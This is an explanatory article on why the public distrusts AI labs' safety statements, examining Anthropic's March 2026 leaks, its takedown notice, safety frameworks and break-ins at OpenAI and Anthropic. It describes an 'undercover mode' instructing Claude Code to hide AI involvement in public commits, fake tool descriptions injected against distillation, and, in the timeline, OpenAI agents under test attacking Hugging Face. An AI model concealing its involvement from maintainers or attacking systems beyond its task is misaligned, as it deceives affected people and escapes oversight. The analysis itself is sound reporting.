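# Distrust of AI labs: how leaks and policy announcements affect belief in their safety statements

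## What are AI labs' safety statements, and what does it mean to be cynical about them?

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best-known labs are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta. A safety statement is any public claim a lab makes about the dangers of its models or whether its precautions are adequate.

During 2026 the labs' warnings grew louder, while leaks, rewritten policies and security failures gave people reasons to doubt the companies. In late September, the ABC News wire story *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that people were responding to the warnings by asking what the companies had to gain.

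The controversy centres on Anthropic because the main leaks and the most debated policy change were its own. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), researchers who had left OpenAI started the company in 2021 because they feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. A claim about safety has therefore been part of Anthropic's identity from the start, and people notice when its conduct seems inconsistent with that claim.

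### The forms that safety statements take

Labs use blog posts and similar announcements to report a single finding, incident or decision. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, adds that experts thought the attack would need too much computing power to be practical.

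A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities call for which precautions. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted twelve developers with such a document. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, commits the company to testing whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what happens if it has. Earlier versions of the RSP included a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or deployment if adequate safeguards were not in place. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026.

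A system card is a report that a lab publishes with a model, covering the model's tests, capabilities and risks. System cards are long and technical, and most people learn about their contents from news coverage.

Executives also write essays under their own names. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published "The Adolescence of Technology" in January, which Kahn (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. His "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. In July, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had published an essay proposing a US-led standards body for AI, similar to the one that oversees American brokers, as Rubio-Licht (2026) describes in *What AI labs'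 safety pledges still don't solve*. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with a memo that argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

Finally, labs make promises to governments. On 29 September 2026 they signed an accord at the White House to "self-police", which Ya Libnan describes as voluntary. A voluntary commitment is one that no law requires the company to make or keep. Most of what the frameworks promise is also voluntary, although the law has begun to regulate the documents themselves. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, if they materially change it, to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. As Zhu points out, neither set of rules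 requires companies to list what they changed.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can verify only a small part of what labs say about safety. They can read a lab's framework and test a released model by typing requests into it. They cannot see the models the lab keeps for internal use, its full test results, or the discussions in which managers decided that a risk was acceptable. In the encryption case, experts could assess how much computing power the attack would need, but the models that found it were not publicly available.

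*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public documents rarely reveal the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of this secrecy is justified, because details of how a model might assist a weapons project could themselves assist one, but it still leaves companies "checking their own homework". The paper proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits. The lowest corresponds to the best practice of January 2026. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in promoting outside audits, but the labs' own statements support their account of the problem. Ball (2026),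 in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's concession about Anthropic's model cards and risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage from OpenAI's framework stating that published results "may be redacted or summarized where necessary".

Outsiders do check some of the labs' work. Brundage and colleagues note that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still do much of their testing in-house, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal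 safety evaluations*.

Even the published promises are hard to follow over time. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. A reader of those accounts would have missed 64 per cent of the material changes by a strict standard and 30 per cent by a lenient one. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. These figures are provisional because a language model did the first round of coding and no human coded independently of the author. Anthropic is a partial exception because it has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of the RSP since version 2.2.

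### Trust in competence and trust in integrity

If outsiders can check so little, their belief in a safety statement depends largely on whether they trust the speaker. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Someone who reads a system card is in roughly that position. The model describes trust between two people inside an organisation, so applying it to a company and its public is a stretch, though later researchers on AI have used it for similar purposes.

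The 1995 paper "An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" identifies three grounds for trust. Ability means being able to do what one says. Integrity means being honest and keeping one's word, which people judge partly by whether actions match words. Benevolence means goodwill towards the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. A person or company can score high on one and low on another.

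Competence and integrity matter most in the disputes of 2026, and it helps to distinguish them. A lab might promise to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, from theft. One customer may believe that the company sincerely wants to keep thieves out but doubt that its engineers can do it. Another may admire the engineers but expect the managers to cut corners once a rival pulls ahead. A good result in an independent security test should reassure the first customer much more than the second, who needs a commitment that will still bind the company next year. The leaks of March 2026 mainly raised questions about competence, while the end of the pause pledge a month earlier mainly raised questions about integrity.

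### Scepticism, distrust and cynicism

People who do not believe a safety statement may hold quite different attitudes, as one sentence from a lab can illustrate. On 30 November 2026, in the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote of Anthropic, "We therefore delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong. In it, Amodei gave two main reasons for the delay, better security for the model's weights and better alignment (making a model behave as people intend).

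*Scepticism* is withholding belief in a claim until there is evidence for it, and then believing only as much as the evidence supports. A sceptic who reads Amodei's sentence asks how anyone outside could know that the delay took place. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day training starts. The blogger then found some evidence in Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, where the company had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blogger accepted that Anthropic had moved something, while noting that the dates remain the company's own.

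*Distrust* is expecting a person or organisation to fail or to mislead. It goes further than an absence of trust, a distinction that *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier psychological research. A distrustful reader of the same sentence predicts that Anthropic will start training in January whether or not the security work is ready, since the company alone decides what counts as ready and has already withdrawn one promise to stop. Events can count against this prediction. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January. A costly extension would be a reason to distrust the company somewhat less.

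*Cynicism* is the belief that a speaker's stated motives are a cover for self-interest, whatever the speaker does. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and a cynic would say it did so to impress investors and legislators. If Anthropic had trained on schedule, the cynic would have called it greed. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, which seems to confirm the cynic's view, but if they had fallen, the cynic would have said that the company misjudged its audience. Because nothing Anthropic did could change the cynic's verdict, the verdict is not evidence of whether the delay was real or the danger serious.

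A cynic can reasonably reply that labs have so much money at stake that nothing they say should count for much. This may well be right about their incentives. But the cynic should then be able to name something that would count, such as a lab giving up revenue for no visible return, and a person who accepts a test like that is distrustful rather than cynical. Self-interest also doesn't settle whether a statement is true, since a company can profit from an accurate warning.

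In practice people mix these attitudes, often in the same piece. The Tech Trenches post weighs the prospectus carefully but also declares that "the only new thing on November 30 is the ticker". David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's proposals for legislation as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups cannot. Economists can investigate whether compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, but their findings would not show why Amodei made the proposals.

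### Three audiences

Software developers who use the labs' products have the most direct experience. Many use coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code every day and know whether they work as the company promised. Developers also have part of the product, the client code, on their own computers. This program sends requests to a model and carries out the model's actions, but it does not contain the weights. Companies often publish client code in a compressed form that is hard to read. A source map is a debugging file that turns compressed code back into readable source code, so a company that ships one by mistake may have published its source code.

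Pessianzadeh and colleagues analysed about 230,000 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2025 and found that personal experience was the most frequent reason people gave for trusting or distrusting generative AI. The posts concern AI systems rather than the companies behind them, and they predate the events of 2026. Continued use doesn't prove trust either, because, as Mayer and colleagues stress, people cooperate with parties they do not trust, for instance when they lack alternatives.

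Researchers and policy specialists read the frameworks and essays closely and tend to dispute their content. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, commended Amodei for publishing his thoughts but disputed his apparent view that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without arguing for it. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are a start, but safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight. None of these objections depends on Amodei being insincere. The specialists also have a credibility problem. Olson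 (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, observed that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

Most people have neither the daily experience nor the time to read frameworks. An essay in IPS Journal argues that most people cannot assess safety claims about machine learning and rely instead on their confidence in the institutions that develop and regulate it. The essay compares AI to genetically modified food. Roughly 88 per cent of surveyed American scientists regarded that food as safe, but 37 per cent of Americans agreed in 2014 and 27 per cent in 2020. If AI follows that pattern, a better system card will do little to make the public believe a lab's safety claims unless people also trust whoever vouches for it.

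### Main events, September 2023 to November 2026

- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes the first version of its RSP.
- **2024:** Governments and AI companies meet at the AI Seoul Summit, and more developers go on to publish safety frameworks.
- **26 January 2026:** Amodei publishes "The Adolescence of Technology".
- **February 2026:** Anthropic issues version 3.0 of the RSP, without the pause pledge.
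- **March 2026:** Internal Anthropic material leaks, including client code.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents under test attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei calls for a slower pace of development in "We Must Pace the Frontier".
- **29 September 2026:** Leading labs sign the voluntary accord at the White House.
- **26 October 2026:** Anthropic files the prospectus for its share listing.
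- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

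## What did the Anthropic leaks of March 2026 reveal, and how did developers react?

In the last week of March 2026, Anthropic twice accidentally published private material. The first leak consisted mostly of files for its website. The second, five days later, was the source code of Claude Code. Neither leak exposed model weights, and Anthropic said neither exposed sensitive customer data. Both raised doubts about the company's competence, and some of what developers found in the code also raised doubts about its honesty.

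### The unpublished files of 26 March

In the Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, Nolan (2026) reported that the content management system, which stores the text and images for Anthropic's website, made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to do so for many files, and anyone who knew how to query the system could fetch them without logging in. At Fortune's request, Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the system and found close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published. Many were leftover images, banners and logos. The rest included an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, a document about an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives, and a draft blog post about a model called Claude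 Mythos.

*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes at length from the draft post, in which Anthropic called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". The post named a new tier of models "Capybara", above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. Anthropic also wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and that it expected a wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It therefore planned to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their code first.

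The draft had headings and a publication date, which suggests that Anthropic was preparing to launch the model with this warning. Because it was written for the public, it doesn't show what staff said to each other about the danger. When Fortune asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that early customers were testing a new model, which it called "a step change". The official announcement came later.

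Anthropic closed public access to the files the day Fortune alerted it. A spokesperson blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that Claude and the company's other AI tools had nothing to do with it. It was natural to ask whether they were involved, because Anthropic had boasted of automating much of its own software development. The spokesperson also described the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication", which fits the Mythos post but is hard to apply to the image about parental leave.

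Other technology companies have made similar mistakes. Nolan lists two by Apple. In 2018 it revealed the names of new iPhones through its own website, and in late 2025 it left debugging files active in its redesigned App Store, so anyone with a browser could read the site's code. Google has left internal documentation at public addresses. The leak is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was unusually careless. It was still embarrassing, because the company's draft warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

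### The source code of 31 March

Early on 31 March, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the package included a 59.8-megabyte source map. The map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, and the archive held the program's complete source code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the discovery on X at 4:23 a.m. New York time. The post drew more than 30 million views, and developers copied the code to the software-sharing site GitHub within hours.

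The leak exposed Claude Code's client code, which engineers also call the harness and which gives the model its instructions and limits what it may do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, considered this leak potentially more damaging than the first because competitors could learn how the harness worked. The security firm Tanium warned that attackers would also study how the program handles local files and enforces its guardrails.

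Some developers thought the damage was overstated. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* quotes one who wrote, "Anyone who really wanted that already had it," since every user already had the code in compressed form. But compression removes the programmers' comments and the original names in the code, and the comments contained some of the most revealing material. Other developers pointed out that OpenAI and Google had already published the code of their own coding tools, Codex and Gemini CLI. Kim (2026), an independent developer whose analysis of the leak circulated widely, replied that those companies had published a toolkit, not the full inner workings of a flagship product. If the other developers were right, a similar packaging mistake at OpenAI or Google would have revealed much less.

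Anthropic told reporters, "This was a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach." Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave more detail on X. *Claude Code leak* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard, quotes him as saying that releasing the program involved a few manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". He added that the company had since automated more of the process.

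Outsiders disagreed about how bad a failure this was. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. A blogger at AkitaOnRails (2026) rejected a more forgiving theory that blamed a known bug in Bun, the software Anthropic used to build the program. The blogger argued that the bug affected a different part of Bun and that somebody had forgotten to exclude the file. Anthropic's phrase "not a security breach" is accurate if a breach means an intrusion, because nobody broke in. But if Anthropic is right that its safeguards were in place, they failed to catch one missed step.

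An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, and Anthropic withdrew it. Axios therefore counted the March leak as the second in just over a year. DEV Community's *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* (2026) lists another in about September 2025, and InfoQ wrote that March was "reportedly the third instance", but the evidence for the September leak is thinner. Even two leaks by the same route make human error a less satisfying explanation, since a company would be expected to add a check after the first.

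A separate attack on the same day confused users further. Someone put malicious versions of axios, a software library unrelated to the news outlet, on npm for about three hours. Claude Code depends on axios, so people who installed or updated Claude Code through npm in that window may have picked up malware. InfoQ describes the attack as unrelated to Anthropic's mistake.

### The takedown notice

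Anthropic tried to remove the copies from GitHub under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that lets copyright holders ask websites to take down infringing material. According to Ars Technica, the notice GitHub received late on 31 March listed one project repository containing the leaked code and nearly 100 forks, which are other users' copies of a repository. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, explaining that the sender had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed copyright to the same extent as the original.

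GitHub announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) that it would not automatically disable forks along with the original repository unless the notice explicitly included them. So the takedown seems to have spread because of what the notice alleged, not only because GitHub was overzealous.

Many of the disabled repositories were legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one of them, belonging to a developer known as Theo, contained no leaked code. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the takedown an abuse of the DMCA. Anthropic then withdrew most of the request, leaving one repository and 96 forks, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. The company told Bloomberg that the takedown had affected more repositories than it intended. The often repeated figure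 of 8,100 is the number of repositories GitHub first disabled, although Jenkins (2026) uses it as the number of notices in the title *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*.

The takedown also exposed Anthropic to a charge of hypocrisy. TechRadar's *'The irony is rich'* noted that the company had paid $1.5 billion the year before to authors whose books had been pirated for training data. One programmer rewrote the leaked program in another language to keep the information available without risking a takedown. A commenter on the technology news site Slashdot (2026) thought Anthropic could not claim that rewriting someone's work leaves the copyright in place without condemning its own models. The comment does not settle whether a court would accept that comparison. But the company's response to an engineering mistake gave developers a second reason to distrust it, this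 time over its integrity.

### What developers found in the code

Kim wrote that he had spent the morning reading the leaked code and the comments about it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Hacker News users then discussed his post, and a magazine interviewed him, so accounts of the leak that look independent often depend on the same reading of the code. Code for a feature also does not prove that anyone has used it, because companies routinely ship unfinished or experimental features that stay switched off.

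Kim thought the most discussed finding on Hacker News was that Claude Code detected users' frustration. It compared what users typed with a fixed list of swear words and complaints, such as "this sucks", and logged any match. The method is old and uses no AI, and commenters were amused that an AI company relied on it. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* treated it more seriously, as a privacy issue. Kim told the magazine that a match did not change the model's answers and was only a "product health metric", a way to see whether a new version annoyed people more than the last. Cherny similarly called it "one of the signals we use" to judge whether people are having a good experience.

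The detector seems to have run for ordinary users, and Anthropic confirmed its purpose. How Anthropic handled the data afterwards is less clear, because code on a user's computer can't show what the company does with a log on its servers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit, warned that companies can use a signal collected for one purpose in other ways that people don't expect. One commenter linked to an unconfirmed report from a user who blamed the detector for an account ban, but another, who had looked at the code, said the detector only logged data.

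The fake tools were a defence against distillation, which means training a model on the recorded output of another company's model. When the feature was on, Claude Code had Anthropic's servers add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. A competitor that trained its own model on recordings of these exchanges would then be training it on false information. According to Kim, the feature worked only in Anthropic's own command-line program, and only when Anthropic turned it on remotely. He also found a second defence, present only in versions for Anthropic's employees, that replaced some of the model's text with summaries. It is not clear from the code how often Anthropic used the fake tools or whether they ever harmed a competitor's training.

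As Kim said, opinion on this finding depended largely on what people already thought about distillation. He also noted that Anthropic had sent legal threats to OpenCode, a rival coding tool, ten days earlier. One Hacker News user feared that a customer whom Anthropic suspected of copying could no longer tell a poor answer from deliberate sabotage. Kim's description doesn't directly support that fear, since he found no step that picked out suspected copiers or made answers worse. There is a stronger basis for the milder complaint that the feature could add false material to a paying customer's session without telling the customer.

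A more serious allegation received less attention. A user called geoffbp quoted the line "Anthropic employees get stricter/more honest instructions than external use", and nobody replied. If that is right, Anthropic knew how to make its product more candid and kept the improvement for its own staff. But the line reads like an analyst's summary rather than Anthropic's wording, and the comment includes neither the instructions nor a reason for the difference. An innocent explanation would be that Anthropic was trying the change on its employees before giving it to customers, as software companies often do. The company might also have decided that customers preferred a more agreeable assistant. Readers would need the instructions and their later history to tell which explanation is correct.

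VentureBeat also found a note in the code that put the false-claims rate for version 8 of Capybara at 29 to 30 per cent, nearly double the 16.7 per cent for version 4. The article does not explain what Anthropic counted as a false claim or which tasks it used, so the figure can't be read as the share of all the model's statements that were wrong. It is also uncertain which model the note describes, because VentureBeat identified Capybara as a variant of Claude 4.6, whereas the leaked draft used the name for a new tier above Opus. In that draft, Anthropic promised "dramatically higher scores" on several tests. A model can score higher on tests and still make more false claims, but people who read only the draft would not have learned about the increase in false claims.

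According to another note, dated 10 March, a routine for condensing long conversations had failed at least fifty times in a row in 1,279 sessions, wasting about 250,000 requests a day worldwide. Anthropic's engineers fixed it with three lines of code that stop the routine after three failures. Kim admired the fix but criticised other parts of the program, including a single function more than 3,000 lines long. He also found that the program ran every command through 23 numbered security checks, one of which was added after an outside review found a flaw. Some Hacker News users concluded from the messy code that an AI had written it with little supervision. Others replied that most large private programs have similarly messy code.

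### The argument over "undercover mode"

The finding most relevant to honesty was undercover.ts, a file of about 90 lines that gave Claude Code extra instructions when Anthropic's employees used it on public software projects. The instructions, which included the line "Do not blow your cover," applied to commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to each change, and to pull requests, the longer descriptions they write when proposing a change to someone else's project. They forbade the model to mention Anthropic's codenames, unreleased version numbers or internal discussion channels in either. They also forbade "any mention that you are an AI" and any line crediting Claude as a co-author.

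Employees could force the mode on but not off. A comment in the file gave the reason: "This guards against model codename leaks." Kim found that Anthropic's build process removed the function from customers' versions. Scientific American did not mention this limit, so its readers could easily have concluded that every customer's copy hid its involvement. VentureBeat wrote that Anthropic was using Claude Code for "stealth" contributions to public projects. The code makes that plausible, but it does not show how many such contributions employees made or whether any project's maintainers accepted one without knowing that an AI had written it.

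Hacker News had two main discussions of the leak. The larger one received 2,060 points, according to DEV Community (2026). Its top comment, by a user called treexs, hardly mentioned trust. treexs thought the big loss was that competitors could see Anthropic's product plans, including an unreleased assistant, codenamed Kairos, that would keep working in the background. The same comment described undercover mode as simply stripping internal information from employees' public contributions. The sharper dispute was in the discussion of Kim's post. Commenters choose to take part, and a few can dominate. One defender of Anthropic posted so often that another user accused him of spamming the thread. The discussion is therefore useful for its arguments, but it cannot show what share of developers held each view.

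Developers who saw concealment pointed to the instruction's wording. The user mzajc quoted the ban on mentioning AI and concluded that the mode did what its name suggested. In a later copy of the Hacker News discussion, the same argument appears as a question: "If pretending to be a human is not the cover here, what is?" Another user, AnimalMuppet, explained why this mattered to software maintainers, who will want to examine code more closely if an AI wrote it and nobody reviewed it properly, even if it is identical to other code. Someone else proposed that public projects refuse all contributions from Anthropic's employees.

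Defenders of the mode thought that it only protected secrets. They pointed to the examples of forbidden messages, such as "Fix bug found while testing with Claude Capybara". They also noted that any customer can turn off the line that credits Claude, and that the employee who submits the code remains responsible for it. One called the affair a "nothingburger". Another argued that critics should object equally to OpenAI's Codex, which does not disclose its involvement either.

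The text of the instruction supports part of each reading. One purpose was clearly to protect codenames, since the comment in the file says so and most of the forbidden details are internal. But that doesn't explain the ban on mentioning AI help at all. Claude Code was a famous product, so neither the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" nor a note that an unnamed AI had helped would have revealed a secret. Anthropic may have banned all such mentions because a broad rule is safer than one that requires the model to judge which names are secret. That would explain the wording without any wish to deceive, though project maintainers still wouldn't have known that an AI had helped.

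"Pretending to be human" slightly overstates what the instruction said. The instruction, which covered notes attached to code, told the model to write "as a human developer would" but explained that this meant describing only what the change did. The quoted text did not tell the model to deny being an AI if a maintainer asked, and one commenter wondered what it would have done in that case.

The customers' version credited Claude by default but let customers turn the credit off. Anthropic's employees had no such choice when they used their own version on public projects. This difference gives the critics a better argument than the word "undercover" does. A user called robflynn, who had read the file, thought people were probably overreacting and accepted that Anthropic did not want its internal details to leak, but the ban on mentioning AI bothered him: "Why try to hide it?" The published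 code does not explain the ban, and Anthropic did not reply when Scientific American asked for comment.

### The theory that the leaks were deliberate

Two leaks in a week made some people suspect they were deliberate. A Hacker News user called simianwords wrote, "I'm somewhat suspicious of all the leaks from Anthropic," and reminded others of the Mythos draft. Kim had seen a similar theory on Twitter, that someone inside the company was leaking on purpose, but he thought it was probably wrong.

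The theory is most plausible for the first leak. The Mythos draft described a product in glowing terms, and press coverage of a secret document can attract more attention than an ordinary announcement. But the draft was among thousands of mostly worthless files, in a store that visitors to Anthropic's website would not normally see, so a deliberate leak would have depended on a journalist and outside researchers finding it. Anthropic was also about to announce the model. One commenter added that the company was already struggling to meet demand and had little reason to create more.

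The theory of a deliberate leak fits the second leak badly. The undercover instruction shows that Anthropic was trying to keep names such as Capybara out of public view, and even its own employees could not turn the instruction off. Deliberately leaking half a million lines of code that contained those names would have defeated the purpose. The code also revealed product plans and unflattering error rates, and Anthropic then angered developers by trying to remove the copies. The exposure of February 2025 is further evidence for an accident, because Anthropic made the same mistake then, when it had no Mythos to promote.

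A believer could argue that the takedowns were staged too, but then the theory would fit whether Anthropic suppressed the code or left it online, so neither response could count as evidence for it. It is harder to rule out a disgruntled employee acting alone by pointing to the company's interests, since such a person might want to harm the company. That version would need its own evidence, such as a record of who changed the release settings. Neither Fortune's nor Bloomberg's reporting contains any, and Cherny's account of a missed manual step explains the leak without sabotage.

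## Does a leak show that a lab's safety claims are false?

A leak can show that a lab's safety claims are false, but most leaks don't. It depends on the claim and on what the leaked material contains. After the March leaks, some people concluded that Anthropic was careless, others that it could not protect its model weights, and others that it was dishonest. Carelessness would give reason to doubt promises that depend on staff following a procedure. Poor protection of the weights would give reason to doubt any assurance that a dangerous model will stay in the company's hands, and dishonesty would give reason to doubt everything the company says that outsiders cannot check. None of these failings would show that Anthropic's models are less dangerous than it claims, and a dangerous model is more worrying if a careless company holds it.

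### The evidence each conclusion needs

A single mistake is weak evidence of carelessness, because every large software company makes some. Better evidence is how often similar companies make the same mistake and whether this company fixed the cause. The Claude Code leak counts more heavily against Anthropic than the website leak, because Anthropic had already made the same mistake in February 2025.

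Neither March leak came from the systems that hold the model weights, so neither is direct evidence of whether thieves could steal them. Better evidence would be a test in which skilled attackers tried to reach the weights, a count of the employees who can copy them, or a real break-in that came close. It is reasonable to suspect that a company with a sloppy release process also has sloppy access controls, but it may protect the weights, its most valuable asset, more carefully than its website drafts.

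A charge of dishonesty requires a public statement, a private record that conflicts with it, and some reason to think the speaker knew of the conflict at the time. An accidental leak alone provides none of these, because honest companies have accidents too. The company's explanation of the leak could support the charge, for instance if the company blamed human error but an internal message showed that someone had published the leaked code on purpose.

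### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability for calculating how far evidence should change a belief. The calculation depends on how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true and how likely it would be if the belief were false. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab meets its own security standard. A lab that meets the standard has a 20 per cent chance of an embarrassing leak in a given year, and a lab that doesn't has a 40 per cent chance. Now imagine 200 labs, half of which meet the standard. Twenty of the good labs will have a leak, and so will 40 of the bad ones. Only 20 of the 60 labs with leaks meet the standard, so the reader's belief should fall to 33 per cent:

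(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.33

Now suppose the reader also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the lab is honest. Honest and dishonest companies both make packaging mistakes, so the chance of a leak might be 30 per cent for an honest lab and 33 per cent for a dishonest one. By the same calculation, the reader's belief in the lab's honesty falls only from 50 to 48 per cent, so the leak is much weaker evidence about honesty than about security.

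The contents of a leak can matter much more than the fact that it happened. Suppose an honest lab's leaked files have a 5 per cent chance of contradicting one of its public statements, perhaps because two departments failed to talk to each other, and a dishonest lab's files have a 20 per cent chance. If the reader finds a contradiction, belief in the lab's honesty falls from 48 to 19 per cent. If the reader searches the files and finds none, it rises to 52 per cent. The rise is small because most of a company's files have nothing to do with its public claims, so even a dishonest lab's leak would usually contain no contradiction.

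The same reasoning applies to the March leaks. The instruction for Claude Code to hide AI involvement in employees' public contributions is better evidence about Anthropic's honesty than the missed step that exposed the instruction. It shows that Anthropic was willing to conceal one kind of fact from software maintainers, but it doesn't contradict anything Anthropic had said about the dangers of its models.

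People who accept all of this can still disagree because they start from different beliefs. A reader who was 90 per cent sure that the lab met its security standard should still be 82 per cent sure after the leak, while one who started at 10 per cent should drop to 5. They may also disagree about how often a careful lab makes such a mistake. A critic might say that a company which warns about cyberattacks should almost never make one, and put the chance at 2 per cent instead of 20. With that estimate, a reader who started at 50 per cent should drop to 5. The similar mistakes by Apple and Google that Fortune listed suggest that 2 per cent is too low.

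A second leak with an unrelated cause would lower the first reader's probability from 33 to 20 per cent. Two leaks with the same cause shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence, although the lab's failure to fix the cause after the first leak is also evidence.

### Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

Break-ins test a lab's security more directly than accidental publication does. Two became public in the autumn of 2026, and in both cases security researchers broke in and reported it to the company.

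*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) described on 18 September how three researchers at the startup Hacktron AI had reached OpenAI's private code that summer. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". OpenAI issued a fix within 14 hours of hearing from the researchers.

This is stronger evidence of a security problem than the Claude Code leak, because OpenAI meant to keep all of this code private and a competitor could learn more from it. The developers of some outside software had repaired one of the flaws about a year earlier, but OpenAI's user forum still lacked the repair. Leaving a known flaw open for a year suggests carelessness, although a supplier was partly responsible. The quick fix counts in OpenAI's favour. Access to code is not access to weights, and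 the episode has no obvious bearing on OpenAI's honesty.

The break-in supports one of the labs' warnings, that AI was getting better at breaking into computer systems. According to Deutscher, the three researchers first tried an older Claude model, which failed to get past one of OpenAI's defences, but a newer model quickly found a way. A security failure can therefore make a lab's claims about its precautions less believable while making its warnings about the dangers of AI more believable.

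The other break-in was at Anthropic. The Washington Post reported it on 26 October, according to 24 Chasa. TRT Haber noted that the news came hours after Anthropic filed for its share listing. The researchers worked for Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded a few months earlier by former employees of the US government's cost-cutting service DOGE. They were taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

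According to Inc. Russia's detailed summary of the Post's story, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to reach meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. They did so through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

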